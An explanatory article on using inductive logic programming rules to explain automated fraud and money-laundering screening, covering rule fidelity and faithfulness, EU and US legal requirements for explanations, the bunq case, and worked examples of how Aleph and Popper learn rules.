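# Inductive logic programming rules as explanations of AI transaction screening

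## Transaction screening, logic rules and what counts as a faithful explanation

Transaction screening automatically checks payments or accounts for signs of fraud, money laundering or sanctions breaches. Banks and payment firms have long used if-then rules that their staff write, and many still do. Increasingly, they also use classifiers, which learn from past payments to give each new payment a risk score. A classifier made of several hundred decision trees or a neural network may rank payments well, but inspecting it doesn't show why a particular payment scored high.

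Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces rules people can read. An ILP system takes examples and known facts and finds logical rules that, together with the facts, imply the positive examples and not the negative ones. A bank can use these rules to flag payments, or it can keep its classifier and present the rules as an explanation of what the classifier does. In both cases, an analyst sees a short if-then statement next to a suspect payment, but whether the statement gives the actual reason for the flag depends on how the bank uses the rules.

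### From a payment to a decision

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) proposes a system for monitoring payments, such as a transfer from a customer's mobile wallet to an account she has never paid before. The system turns each payment into a row of numbers computed from the account's earlier activity: how many payments left it in the past hour, how many different parties it dealt with in a day, and how unusual the amount is. LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, converts the row into a score between 0 and 1. Below 0.10, nothing happens. From 0.10 to 0.60, an analyst takes a quick look at the account's history, and from 0.60 to 0.95, the analyst opens a case and checks linked accounts. At 0.95 or above, the case goes on a fast track towards a report to the authorities. These cut-offs are illustrative, and a real operator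 would set its own. An alert is a payment or account that the system flags for action or human review.

The alert reaches the analyst with a short explanation that lists the three inputs that contributed most to the score, how far the account has moved from its own behaviour over the previous 30 days, and whether separate anomaly detectors agree. Nahimana and Gaba want every alert to be defensible in terms of activity an outsider could observe, such as a sixfold jump in the pace of payments followed by transfers to seven new parties within half an hour.

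Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, a bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, starting when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious rather than when software flags it. The software can flag legitimate activity, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. After an analyst researches the alert, a designated person or committee decides whether to file, and the bank records the reason. Guidance that the US agencies issued in October 2025 now governs the documentation of decisions not to file. The bank may therefore release a payment, refuse it, or report it, and the report may well concern a payment that went through weeks earlier.

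Which of these endings is likely depends on the type of screening. Card fraud scoring has to be fast. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of screening. The terminal first checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then refuse some payments within milliseconds; one sample rule denies any internet purchase from an unsecured website. The firm authorises the remaining payments, then scores them with hand-written rules and a trained model, in time to block the card before the next fraud. In the last layer, investigators phone cardholders and label each alert genuine or fraudulent, and those labels become training data. According to another part of the handbook, scoring takes less than a second, while an investigation can take days or weeks. Investigators can therefore check only a small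 number of payments in time, which Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues count among the main difficulties of the field in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*.

Money-laundering monitoring mostly reviews past activity, and the evidence usually lies in a pattern across many payments. The case for classifiers here rests largely on workload. Nahimana and Gaba tested their system on 1.43 million synthetic payments, about 1,700 of them laundering. A baseline of fixed rules raised some 152,000 alerts and caught 525 laundering payments. LightGBM, a classifier set for about 90 per cent precision (the share of alerts that are right), raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were right. It missed 1,633 laundering payments, and the fixed rules, run at a very different setting, caught about eight times as many as it did. But no team can read 152,000 alerts, whereas Nahimana and Gaba estimate that the classifier's alerts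 would occupy about three analysts at a million payments a day. A US examiner might still object to a threshold chosen on those grounds, because FFIEC's examination procedures warn banks against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to the staff they have.

Sanctions screening is simpler than screening for fraud or money laundering. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* (2019), a set of recommendations from an association of international banks, defines it as comparing one string of text with another, such as a payee's name with the names on a government list. "Fuzzy" matching allows for variant spellings. Banks commonly screen cross-border payments before completing them, and a reviewer uses further details, such as a date of birth, to tell a true match from a false one, then records the rationale. The reason for an alert, that two names are similar, is visible in the alert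 itself. Learned rules are much more useful for explaining fraud and money laundering alerts, which can rest on a dozen weak signals at once.

### Who reads the explanation

Four kinds of reader may need an explanation of an alert, and they don't need the same thing from it.

The analyst has to quickly check the stated facts against the account's history and decide whether they justify suspicion. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (August 2025), the Wolfsberg Group's banks concede that newer models make this job harder. Under the old rules, the trigger for an alert was "clear to the analyst but also blunt"; in more advanced systems, a mixture of factors and trends triggers the alert. The banks suggest having large language models summarize the most predictive features. That may help the analyst read the alert, but it adds another text whose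 connection to the score somebody has to verify.

A customer whose payment is refused wants to know which facts about her or the payment led to the refusal, so that she can correct any that are wrong. A bank that suspects card fraud often phones her, but one that suspects money laundering may tell her nothing, because US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report.

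Internal model validators work for the bank but did not build the system. The Wolfsberg Group says they should examine the model's design, inputs, assumptions, thresholds and outputs, along with back-testing against past data. To validate an explanation, they must be able to run it on many payments, including some outside the training data, and compare each result with the model's.

A supervisor, finally, judges the process more than the single case. FFIEC expects management to document its filtering criteria and thresholds and to be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks. It calls the decision to file a report an inherently subjective judgement, and tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has an effective procedure and follows it. For that the supervisor needs a trail from the decision back to the evidence, and some assurance that the logic in the bank's documents is the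 logic that ran. (The duties behind these expectations differ by country and by type of decision.)

### Reading a rule

Here is a rule of the sort that ILP produces:

`isFraud(X) ← transfer(X), external_dest(X)`

In plain English, the rule is "Payment X is fraudulent if X is a transfer and X has an external destination." The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". X is a variable, so the rule covers every payment. In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection*, Wolfson and Acar (2024) obtained this rule from PaySim, a simulated set of mobile-money payments, though their name for the transfer condition is slightly longer.

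The names `isFraud`, `transfer` and `external_dest` are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of things. A predicate can link two things, as in `paid(anna, bob)`. Applying a predicate to a particular payment yields a fact, such as `transfer(p1)`. The part of the rule before the arrow is its head, and the part after it is its body. If everything in the body is true, the head is true too. ILP systems usually also treat anything that the records do not make true as false, which *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) calls the closed-world assumption. So if a bank's data feed fails and the fact `external_dest(p1)` never arrives, the rule raises no alert on p1 and gives no sign that anything is missing.

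The rule is easy to read, but a reader can still misunderstand it. Wolfson and Acar set the "external destination" flag when the recipient's balance after the payment was zero in the data, a gap that they associate with payments to merchants. A reader could easily take the flag to mean an account at another bank. Another rule from their experiments contains the condition `amount > 1.297`, which means more than 1.297 standard deviations above the average payment, because they had rescaled the column beforehand. ILP needs true-or-false facts, so somebody has to define predicates that turn each column of a payment table into such facts before learning starts. If those definitions are unclear, any explanation that uses the predicates will be unclear too.

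### What an ILP system has to find

An ILP task has three ingredients: background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. Background knowledge is the collection of facts and definitions that the system receives before it learns. The task is to find a set of rules R such that

B ∪ R ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ R ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where the symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Put in words, the facts and the rules together must imply every positive example and no negative one.

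Suppose B contains the facts `transfer(p1)`, `external_dest(p1)`, `transfer(p2)` and `external_dest(p3)`, and that investigators found p1 fraudulent and p2 and p3 genuine. The rule `isFraud(X) ← transfer(X)` correctly implies that p1 is fraudulent, but it fails because it implies the same of p2. The rule `isFraud(X) ← external_dest(X)` fails because it also implies that p3 is fraudulent. A rule with both conditions in its body covers only p1, so it solves the task.

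This rule may not be the only solution. If p1 were also the only payment made at night, `isFraud(X) ← night(X)` would fit the three examples equally well. The choice between the rules would then depend on how the system searches and on its language bias, the limits its designers set on which rules it may consider.

The strict form of the task suits clean data. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, observe that standard ILP techniques satisfy all examples exactly, so small errors in the examples can make the rules much worse. Fraud labels contain many errors because investigators check few payments and sometimes misjudge them. Cropper and Dumančić therefore state a looser aim, which is for the rules to imply as many positive examples and as few negative examples as possible.

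In the ILP literature, including *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), a set of rules is "complete" when it implies all the positive examples and "consistent" when it implies no negative ones. Both properties compare the rules with labels. Research on explanation uses "complete" differently, to mean how well the rules describe another model.

### Three ways to use the rules

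In the simplest arrangement, the learned rules, called deciding rules, produce the alert themselves when a payment meets their conditions, and no other model is involved. Poor rules will lead the bank to raise poor alerts, but it can still state exactly why it raised them.

Surrogate rules imitate another model, which continues to produce the alerts. The bank trains, say, a neural network, then fits rules to its outputs or internal weights, a method called rule extraction. Rule extraction does not require ILP or even a neural network. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, extract a short list of rules from models in the same family as LightGBM. The bank keeps the accuracy of the complicated model and gains a readable set of rules. But if the rules and the model disagree about a payment, the model's output determines whether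 there is an alert.

Differentiable rule learners are harder to classify. They attach numerical weights to candidate rules, or to the parts used to build them, and adjust the weights by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced an influential early version, Neural LP, and a way to display the trained model as logical rules. Differentiable ILP (∂ILP), the method Wolfson and Acar use, works on the same principle with a different kind of model. These learners can tolerate noisy examples, but their predictions come from the whole weighted mixture, and the printed rules are a simplified version of it.

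The amount of tidying done to extracted rules varies. *GLIDR* (2025), which introduces a more recent learner of this type, includes a rule for "niece", learned from data on family relations, that matched neither the uncle–niece relation nor the aunt–niece relation but something in between. The paper also tests several methods of extracting rules from the trained weights, and none did best for every rule. Tena Cucala and colleagues write that papers in the field often claim their printed rules "approximate" or "explain" the model without justifying the claim, and then judge the rules by inspection.

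Whether a rule is a faithful explanation depends more on what the bank runs than on which software found the rule. Wolfson and Acar translated a printed rule into a database query and ran it on the payment table, so the rule determined the result and the weights served only to find the rule. If they had instead scored payments with the weighted model and shown the rule to an analyst, the rule would have been a description of that model, possibly an inaccurate one.

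### When rules match a model, and when they explain it

Once a model and a set of rules exist side by side, the obvious check is to run both on the same payments and count agreements. Fidelity is the share of cases in a given dataset on which the rules and the model give the same output. Researchers report it often because it is cheap to compute, but it depends heavily on the dataset. Consider a file of two payments:

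| Payment | Transfer | External destination | Sent at night | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | yes | yes | yes | alert | alert |
| p2 | yes | no | no | no alert | no alert |

The network alerts on transfers made at night, while the rules alert on transfers to external destinations. They agree on both payments, so fidelity is 100 per cent, but the rules give the wrong reason for the alert on p1. Two more payments would expose the difference: an external transfer at noon, where only the rules raise an alert, and a midnight transfer to an ordinary account, where the network raises an alert that the rules can't explain.

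Fidelity is an even weaker measure when the events being detected are rare. In Nahimana and Gaba's test, LightGBM flagged 72 of 1,425,678 payments. An empty rule list, which never raises an alert, would agree with LightGBM on all the other payments, so its fidelity would exceed 99.99 per cent even though it would explain nothing. A fidelity figure for transaction screening therefore means little without separate figures for the payments the model flagged and those the rules flagged.

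Logicians have a stricter standard, which covers every possible input as well as the recorded ones. M(D) is the set of facts that the model predicts from a dataset D, and R(D) is the set that the rules derive from D.

- The rules are sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, so that they never derive anything the model does not predict.
- They are complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, so that they derive everything the model predicts.
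- They are equivalent to the model if both hold.

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, illustrate the failures with a medical model. It predicts that Alice has flu from data showing that she has a fever and has been in contact with Bob, a flu patient. An extracted rule that assigns a patient every disease the symptom could indicate would be unsound, because it would yield tuberculosis as well as flu, and the model never predicted tuberculosis. An incomplete set of rules may contain none that yields the flu prediction. Wang and colleagues also construct a model that predicts flu only after contact with at least two flu patients, whereas a rule in Datalog, a simple language for deriving new facts from stored ones, applies after contact with just one. On records where every patient had either no such contact or several,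 the rule would have perfect fidelity but still be unsound.

Wang and colleagues, like Tena Cucala and colleagues, call rules "faithful" if they are both sound and complete. The word is unfortunate, because an explanation can match a model on every input and still misdescribe it. For example, a network might flag all transfers and ignore the recipient's country. Someone could extract two rules from it, one flagging transfers that go abroad and the other flagging transfers that stay at home. Every transfer does one or the other, so the rules are equivalent to the network. But an analyst who looks up a flagged payment to Kenya will find the rule about transfers abroad and wrongly conclude that the foreign destination counted against the customer. "Faithfulness" is better reserved for the degree to which an explanation identifies what drives the model's decision rather than only reproducing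 its output.

Bonasera and Carrizosa similarly distinguish external fidelity, or agreement in predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns the process behind them, and note that the first does not guarantee the second. A common way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the inputs by their importance to each model and measure how closely the two rankings agree. This would detect the network that relies on the hour while the rules rely on the destination. The measure is coarse, however, because two models can rank their inputs identically but combine them in different ways.

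A bank needs explanations that would survive an audit, which means an outsider can re-run them on the record, trace them to evidence, and confirm that they were the basis of the decision. Deciding rules meet the third condition if the bank can show that it ran the version it presents. They can still fail the second if, for example, nobody recorded that `external_dest` stands for a zero balance. Surrogate rules can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. In the two-payment file, an analyst with only the rule and the record can re-run the rule on p1, get an alert, verify that the payment was a transfer to an external destination, and find nothing wrong. A validator with access to the network can change only the hour of the payment and see the alert disappear, which shows that the decision depended on something the rule omits.

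## What laws and supervisors require an explanation to show

Some of the main EU and US texts on automated screening entitle customers or supervisors to an explanation, but none requires a bank to explain an alert with logical rules. EU data protection law comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because the EU's highest court has interpreted it as giving people a right to learn how a firm actually reached its decision. But that right has large gaps, including one for customers whom a bank suspects of money laundering.

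### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person may give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

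An alert that only puts a payment in an analyst's queue probably isn't a decision of this kind, because the analyst still has to decide. A system that blocks a card before anyone reviews the case may be making one, depending on how badly the block affects the customer.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score and other information CK received suggested very good credit standing, so they could hardly explain the refusal.

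The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and it has to let her see which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If the real profile differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

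An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive much more so that she could check the explanation: the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals within which different data earned the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal. CK therefore has a right to a true account of the procedure, but not necessarily to the material she would need to verify it herself.

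### What the judgment implies for surrogate rules

The words "actually applied" pose a difficulty for a bank that explains a neural network with surrogate rules, although the case did not involve rule extraction. In the previous section's two-payment example, the network flagged p1 because it was a transfer at night, while the surrogate rule cited its external destination. A bank that gave the customer this rule would be describing a procedure it never applied. The customer would conclude that the same transfer to an ordinary account would have gone through, when the network would have flagged it too. She might spend her appeal proving that the destination was harmless.

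The bank could test the network as a validator would, by changing one fact at a time, and then truthfully tell her that the same transfer at noon would not have raised an alert. It could do this even if nobody at the bank could read the network's weights, so a counterfactual explanation doesn't need logical rules.

A simplified account may still be acceptable. The Court wants explanations to be short, and it relied on official guidelines that let a firm describe the criteria behind a decision without disclosing the full algorithm. A surrogate rule might serve as that description if the bank has checked that the rule's conditions drove the particular decision, which high fidelity alone would not establish.

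Deciding rules are better explanations because the bank did apply them, but they can still mislead a customer who sees only one. Suppose one rule flags transfers to external destinations, another flags transfers at night, and both cover p1. If the bank shows the customer only the first rule, she will again think that a different destination would have prevented the flag. To give her a correct counterfactual, the bank has to re-run the whole rule set on the altered payment, not just negate a condition in the rule it showed her.

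### The AI Act and the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, many of which are listed in Annex III. The annex includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud (Council of the European Union, 2024). The exemption does not explicitly cover money laundering, but a system that only monitors accounts for laundering would seem to fall outside the credit entry anyway, since it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide on loans would find it much harder to rely on the exemption.

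The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left this exemption unchanged. The amendment postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they don't yet bind even credit-scoring systems. It also introduced codes for the types of AI that certification bodies are competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI and expert systems, and another covers machine learning on structured data. An ILP system could plausibly belong under either. The codes don't give readable rules lighter treatment. Having readable rules also doesn't take a system outside the Act, which excludes software that runs only on rules defined by people but doesn't exclude software that learns its rules from data.

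*Article 86, EU AI Act* (2024) gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and only where EU law does not already provide it. If an exempt fraud detector stops a customer's payment, the customer cannot use this right and has to rely on the GDPR.

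The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, deals with screening more directly. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks and other covered firms to make decisions with automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

- The systems may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who its customers are and how they use their accounts.
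- A human must meaningfully intervene in decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to raise or lower the level of checks.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

An inspector can check the first condition quite easily for deciding rules. Every predicate in a rule refers to some data, so the inspector can trace that data to its source and see whether the bank was allowed to use it. Tracing the data in surrogate rules doesn't show everything the network used. The network might use a customer's location history that appears in none of the rules, because they can imitate its outputs well enough without it.

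The second condition leaves a gap that matters for payment screening. The list does not expressly cover a bank that refuses a single payment from an existing account holder, because an occasional transaction is one for somebody with no continuing relationship with the firm. The right to an explanation has no such limit. No court has yet had to decide how accurate the explanation must be, but judges might well follow the reasoning in CK's case.

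### US guidance since April 2026

Until recently, US banks worked from a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, on managing the risk that a faulty or misused model leads to bad decisions, and a 2021 statement that applied the same principles to anti-money-laundering systems. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced both on 17 April with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Monitoring for money laundering no longer has its own model guidance. A monitoring system falls under the general guidance only if it counts as a model.

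The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind "their design or use". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the narrower definition is meant to reduce the number of systems that the guidance covers. A blocking rule that an investigator writes by hand will usually fall outside the definition. Learned rules are harder to classify because they also run deterministically, but an ILP system that chose them by counting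 how many fraudulent and genuine payments each one covers has used statistics in their design. A bank that left them off its list of models because they look like its handwritten rules would be taking a risk. With surrogate rules, there is little doubt that the guidance covers the system, because the network that raises the alerts is plainly a model.

Under this guidance, a bank validates a model by examining its conceptual soundness, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. When a bank can't practically evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. They do not define these measures or require them to be faithful. So a bank could offer extracted rules as one piece of evidence about a network, but would still have to test the network itself. The agencies also generally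 regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, and money-laundering monitoring is one such use.

A bank that buys its screening model may never receive the code or the training data, but the agencies still expect it to understand the model's design and performance. Without the code or data, the bank can extract rules only from the model's inputs and outputs, so it is less likely to discover when the reasons in those rules are wrong.

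The guidance excludes generative AI. If a bank followed the Wolfsberg Group's suggestion and had a language model summarise the reasons for each alert, the guidance could cover the model that scores payments but not the one that explains the scores. The agencies still expect banks to set appropriate controls for excluded tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, also announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

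### What supervisors elsewhere look for

The fullest discussion of these problems for bank supervisors is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It compares model guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (the US texts have since been replaced). Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name. In the others it follows from more general duties, such as documenting a model's logic or having independent staff validate it. The guidelines demand more scrutiny of riskier models. Explainability therefore matters most for models that nobody can explain, since these tend to get a high risk rating.

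Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact may not faithfully represent the model's decision, that a misleading explanation can look plausible, and that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They consider decision trees inherently interpretable because a reader can follow them from condition to condition, and a short list of decision rules would presumably qualify too. They still think regulators may have to accept complex models that perform better but are harder to explain, as long as banks put adequate safeguards in place.

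National supervisors differ on how much a bank has to understand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model bought from a supplier unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity, which leads to closer scrutiny rather than a ban. According to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA made explainability a key point in its December 2024 guidance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA looked more deeply at explainability where a bank had to justify its decisions to people such as clients, auditors or the supervisor. It wanted to understand what drives an AI application or how it behaves under different conditions.

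FINMA's standard is the closest of the supervisory standards to a test of faithfulness, because a surrogate model's agreement with a network on last year's payments would not be enough to meet it.

### bunq against the Dutch central bank

The dispute between the online bank bunq and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, concerned a learned approach to checking and monitoring customers. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer, so that it can notice activity that doesn't fit. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, bunq assigned each new customer a "regular user profile" derived from customer data with the help of AI. Most customers stayed within their profile, which might, for example, describe someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up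 to 150 payments a month and holds no more than €10,000.

DNB did not accept that giving every new customer the same profile amounted to investigating the purpose of the relationship. It also doubted that bunq monitored its customers adequately, and in 2019 instructed the bank to change its approach. bunq went to court. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled that the law does not prescribe a method for establishing the purpose of a relationship, and that bunq could use its profile for this and monitor payments on that basis. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* adds that a bank may use data analysis and statistical research even though this means relying on assumptions about a new customer.

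After the ruling, bunq (2022) announced that it had won a landmark case over modern technology. In its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), DNB pointed to the breaches that the tribunal had confirmed, including failures to investigate where customers' money came from and to apply the stricter checks for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials. DNB acknowledged that, according to the tribunal, it had not sufficiently substantiated some of its other findings.

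The tribunal did not decide whether bunq could explain an individual alert, so the case does not permit opaque monitoring, although people sometimes read it that way. DNB had no trouble reading the customer profile, which consisted of an age range, a payment count and a maximum balance and was about as easy to read as an ILP rule. DNB objected that the profile gave the bank too little information about the particular customer, and making it more readable would not have met that objection.

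bunq's later trouble had more to do with its response to alerts. In DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the central bank announced a €2.6 million penalty for serious deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022. According to Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025), bunq had not sufficiently followed up alerts in four high-risk customer files. bunq objected, and DNB upheld the fine in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), or decision on the objection, that October. A supervisor may accept the way a bank generates alerts and still punish it for what its staff do with them.

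### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

No lawmaker or supervisor mentioned here sets a minimum fidelity for surrogate rules or requires rules to be sound and complete in the logical sense. Only the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, clearly excludes plausible but false reasons, and only for decisions under Article 22. FINMA's questions suggest a similar approach for Swiss banks. The US agencies largely let banks choose the method.

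To satisfy the strictest of these texts, a bank would need an explanation that is true of the particular decision, refers to data the bank was allowed to use, and is short enough for the customer to act on. It would also need records that let a court or supervisor check the explanation against the system that made the decision. Rules that make the decision themselves can meet this standard if the bank keeps those records. Surrogate rules also require tests on the model they imitate, and a bank that has run those tests may find it safer to report the results than to show the rules.

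### What a bank may not reveal

Like US law, the new EU regulation forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her for suspected money laundering. It also forbids the bank to tell her that it is assessing her transactions for a possible report. Either disclosure is called tipping off. If a bank told a customer that a rule about rapid onward transfers had flagged her account, it would in effect warn her of its suspicion, and she could move the money before the police acted. Article 76 therefore gives customers no right to an explanation where a report is concerned. The bank must still be able to explain the case to its supervisor.

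The Court of Justice has weakened the protection of trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would compromise a firm's business secrets, but the Court held that a member state can't settle the matter in advance. A firm that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. This could matter a good deal for surrogate rules, because an authority that obtained the real scoring procedure could compare the rules with the network, which a customer can't do.

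A third difficulty is that criminals can use a published rule to work out how to avoid it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and launderers have long split their deposits to stay below that amount, which is now itself a crime. A learned rule with an exact threshold would invite the same response. Counterfactual explanations are especially risky. Saying that a transfer would have gone through at noon helps an honest customer, but it also shows a fraudster when to send one. The Court did not address evasion in CK's case, where the dispute was over trade secrets and other people's data. The GDPR does allow EU and national lawmakers to restrict the right of access where necessary and proportionate to prevent crime.

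These limits can make a rule suitable for a supervisor and useless to a customer. Suppose an ILP system has learned the following rule:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(X, Y), reported(Y)`

Suppose an ILP rule flags any customer who has paid somebody the bank has already reported to the authorities. It flags Anna because she has paid Bob, whom the bank reported last month. A supervisor can look up both facts, re-run the rule and ask whether one payment to a reported person is enough grounds for suspicion. The bank can't show Anna the same rule, because she would learn that it had reported Bob. If it told her only that her payment to Bob was the problem, she could still guess that he had been reported. That explanation would also omit the condition that mattered, leaving her unable to argue that the report was mistaken or that she barely knows Bob. The most the bank can offer her may be a review by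 an employee who is allowed to see the whole rule. ILP is particularly good at learning relations between accounts, so banks that use it are likely to meet this problem more often than banks whose classifiers use only a customer's own payments.

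## How inductive logic programming learns rules from payment records

An investigator could have written the rule that flagged Anna for paying a reported customer, or an ILP system could have found it by generating many candidate rules and testing them against labelled accounts. ILP systems search in different ways and can produce different rules from the same records. Some of the choices that determine which rule a system produces are not visible in the rule itself.

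### A small example

Suppose a bank wants to find accounts that criminals use to receive money. Its records contain eight facts:

`paid(r,a)`, `paid(r,b)`, `paid(r,d)`, `paid(s,c)`, `reported(r)`, `new(a)`, `new(b)`, `new(c)`

The fact `paid(r,a)` means that r paid a, `reported(r)` means that the bank has reported r to the authorities, and `new(a)` means that account a opened recently. Investigators have judged accounts a and b suspicious and cleared accounts c and d.

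| Account | Received money from | Sender reported | New | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | r | yes | yes | suspicious |
| b | r | yes | yes | suspicious |
| c | s | no | yes | innocent |
| d | r | yes | no | innocent |

The rule to find is:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(Y,X), reported(Y), new(X)`

Under this rule, an account is suspicious if it is new and has received money from a reported account. Without the condition `new(X)`, the rule would also flag d, and without `reported(Y)`, it would flag c. A classifier that reads one row per account could learn this pattern only if somebody had added a column for money from reported senders. An ILP system can learn it by combining facts about separate accounts, which is its main attraction for payment data.

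### Aleph: generalising from one account

Aleph, one of the systems that Cropper and Dumančić describe in detail, starts from a single positive example and collects the facts connected to it. Take account a. It is new and received money from r. The bank has reported r, which also paid b and d, and b is new. Replacing each account with a variable gives a long rule:

`suspicious(X) ← new(X), paid(Y,X), reported(Y), paid(Y,Z), new(Z), paid(Y,W)`

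This is the bottom clause, the most specific rule that Aleph will consider for account a. Its length depends on the mode declarations, in which the designers state which predicates a rule may use and how their arguments may connect. If the designers let Aleph trace payments only from receiver to sender, the last three conditions never appear. These conditions are redundant here, because whenever the first three hold, X can stand in for both Z and W. In a real payment file, one sender may have hundreds of counterparties, so the bottom clause can become very long.

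Aleph then looks for a more general rule that uses only some of these conditions. It starts with a rule that has no conditions, which would flag every account, and adds conditions from the bottom clause. A simple score for each rule it tries is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones.

| Conditions | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
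| none | a, b | c, d | 0 |
| `paid(Y,X)` | a, b | c, d | 0 |
| `new(X)` | a, b | c | 1 |
| `new(X), paid(Y,X)` | a, b | c | 1 |
| `paid(Y,X), reported(Y)` | a, b | d | 1 |
| `paid(Y,X), reported(Y), new(X)` | a, b | none | 2 |

Aleph chooses the last rule. It also covers b, although Aleph built the bottom clause from a alone. If any positive examples remained uncovered, Aleph would pick one and build another rule.

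With the same table, a different search could miss the answer. Adding `paid(Y,X)` to `new(X)` improves nothing, because every account in the example has received a payment. It helps only when combined with `reported(Y)`. TILDE, an ILP system that grows decision trees, adds a condition only if doing so separates the examples better, so it would stop at `new(X)` and flag c. Its designers can avoid this with a setting called lookahead, which makes TILDE try the two conditions together. Someone who saw only TILDE's rule could not tell that lookahead was off.

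### Popper: learning from rules that fail

Popper, a more recent system, generates whole rules and narrows its search using the ones that fail. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) describes its loop. A constraint solver generates candidates, starting with the smallest, and Popper tests each one on the examples. If a candidate covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, Popper saves it and looks for the smallest combination of saved candidates that covers all the positive examples. It then uses the test result to exclude other candidates and repeats the loop.

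Suppose Popper tries `suspicious(X) ← new(X)`, which wrongly flags c. Adding another rule can't remove that flag, so Popper excludes every rule set that contains this rule without testing any of them. It keeps the stricter versions of the rule, which include the target rule, because an extra condition might prevent c from being flagged.

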